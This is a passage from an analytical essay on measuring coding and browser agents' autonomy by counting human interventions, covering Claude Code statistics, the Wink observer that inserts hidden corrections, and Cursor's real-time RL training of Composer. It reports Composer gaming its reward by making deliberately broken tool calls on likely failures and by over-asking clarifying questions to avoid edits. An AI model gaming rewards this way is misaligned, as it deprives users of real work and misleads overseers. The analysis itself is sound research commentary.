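In a final study, the researchers built a trained model into the browser agent, so that it asked for help only when the model predicted that the user would intervene. Four of the original participants and 12 new ones used this version. Their ratings were 36.8% higher than the original participants' ratings of the old version. This figure is an average over six questions, including how much of the work users had to do, how much control they felt they had and whether the agent saved them time, although the paper calls it an increase in rated usefulness.

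Participants were not randomly assigned to the two versions, and the returning participants had already used the old one. The new version also interrupted people less. Participants might have liked it just as much if it had asked equally few questions at random moments, but the study didn't test this.

An agent that asks for help when it predicts an interruption also changes the data for its next round of training. Users who would have stepped in now answer a question instead, so a model trained only on voluntary interventions would have fewer examples of the moments it predicts well. The engineer needs to record whether the user or the agent started each exchange.

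A model trained on CowCorpus would learn to predict an intervention wherever users usually step in, whether or not it helps. The controllers HiSentinel and SURE-Act instead predict when an intervention would help. When Zhao and colleagues labelled moments for HiSentinel, they also considered whether the agent could recover by itself.

### Counting interventions to measure autonomy

Developers use the number of interventions to measure how independently an agent works. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, its employees went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3 times, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

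The higher success rate makes it more likely that the agent improved and less likely that employees simply stopped paying attention. But that rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the average number of interventions appears to cover all sessions. Claude also judged how hard each task was and whether the task succeeded.

Shorter sessions could produce the same fall. If the average session shrank from 9 turns to 5.5, interventions per session would drop from 5.4 to 3.3, even though people still stepped in 0.6 times per turn. The mix of tasks can change too. Among Claude Code users in general, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026.

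Anthropic interprets the fall in interventions among its employees as greater autonomy, and the higher interruption rate among experienced users as part of a shift towards it. Both interpretations are plausible, so an intervention count can rise or fall as people give an agent more freedom, and it should be interpreted alongside other evidence.

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized test of an automatic observer for coding agents at Meta. Every few steps, the observer checks whether the agent has ignored instructions, got stuck in a loop or misused a tool. If so, it adds a correction, hidden from the user, to the conversation. The observer ran on half the traffic for 15 days. Engineers intervened 4.2% less per session in that half, a statistically significant difference. Because the two groups ran at the same time, changes in the product or in the mix of tasks can't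 easily explain the difference.

The number of interventions measures how much oversight people gave, although Nanda and colleagues call it a direct measure of how much oversight the agent required. Engineers might also have intervened less if the hidden corrections made the agent look more competent without improving its code.

In a separate test, the observer found misbehaviour in 15.1% of its checks when it could correct the agent and 18.6% when it could only watch. That is a relative drop of 19%, much larger than the 4.2% drop in interventions. The gap may arise because people intervene for many reasons besides the kinds of misbehaviour the observer looks for, as the Claude Code data suggest. The observer may also have overestimated the effect of its corrections, since it was evaluating them itself. The two tests also used different units, so the figures can't establish why the drops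 differ.

Anthropic's study of expertise uses measures that don't depend on interventions. A classifier lists the important decisions in each session and attributes each to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The study also counts the agent's actions per prompt, which averaged about 10. These measures help show whether an agent with a low intervention count did a lot alone or had little to do, but they cover only interactive sessions. Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity, and an intervention count of zero means little there because usually nobody is present to step in.

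### Training on users' reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on the reactions of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects user responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. Their account shows what can happen when engineers train a deployed agent on reactions similar to interruptions, but it does not name interruptions as one of the signals, so it isn't evidence that training on the stop button works.

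People judge an agent by what they have come to expect from it, but with such a short cycle, nearly all the feedback concerns the version being trained. In a comparison with an earlier version, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. Dissatisfied messages can fall because users stop bothering to complain, but the rise in kept edits makes the drop more convincing, since users who had merely stopped complaining would have had no reason to keep more of the code.

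Jackson and colleagues also report two unwanted behaviours. One arose because they initially excluded attempts in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. For example, if a task has a 30% chance of success, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, an honest attempt earns −0.4 on average, whereas an attempt with a broken call receives neither reward nor penalty. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

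The other behaviour resembles that of the simulated lander, which hovered to avoid being stopped. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of those questions were probably useful, since users leave out important details, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. The engineers noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward to stabilize its behaviour. Counting complaints or interruptions might not have revealed the problem, because people have little to interrupt when an agent only asks questions.
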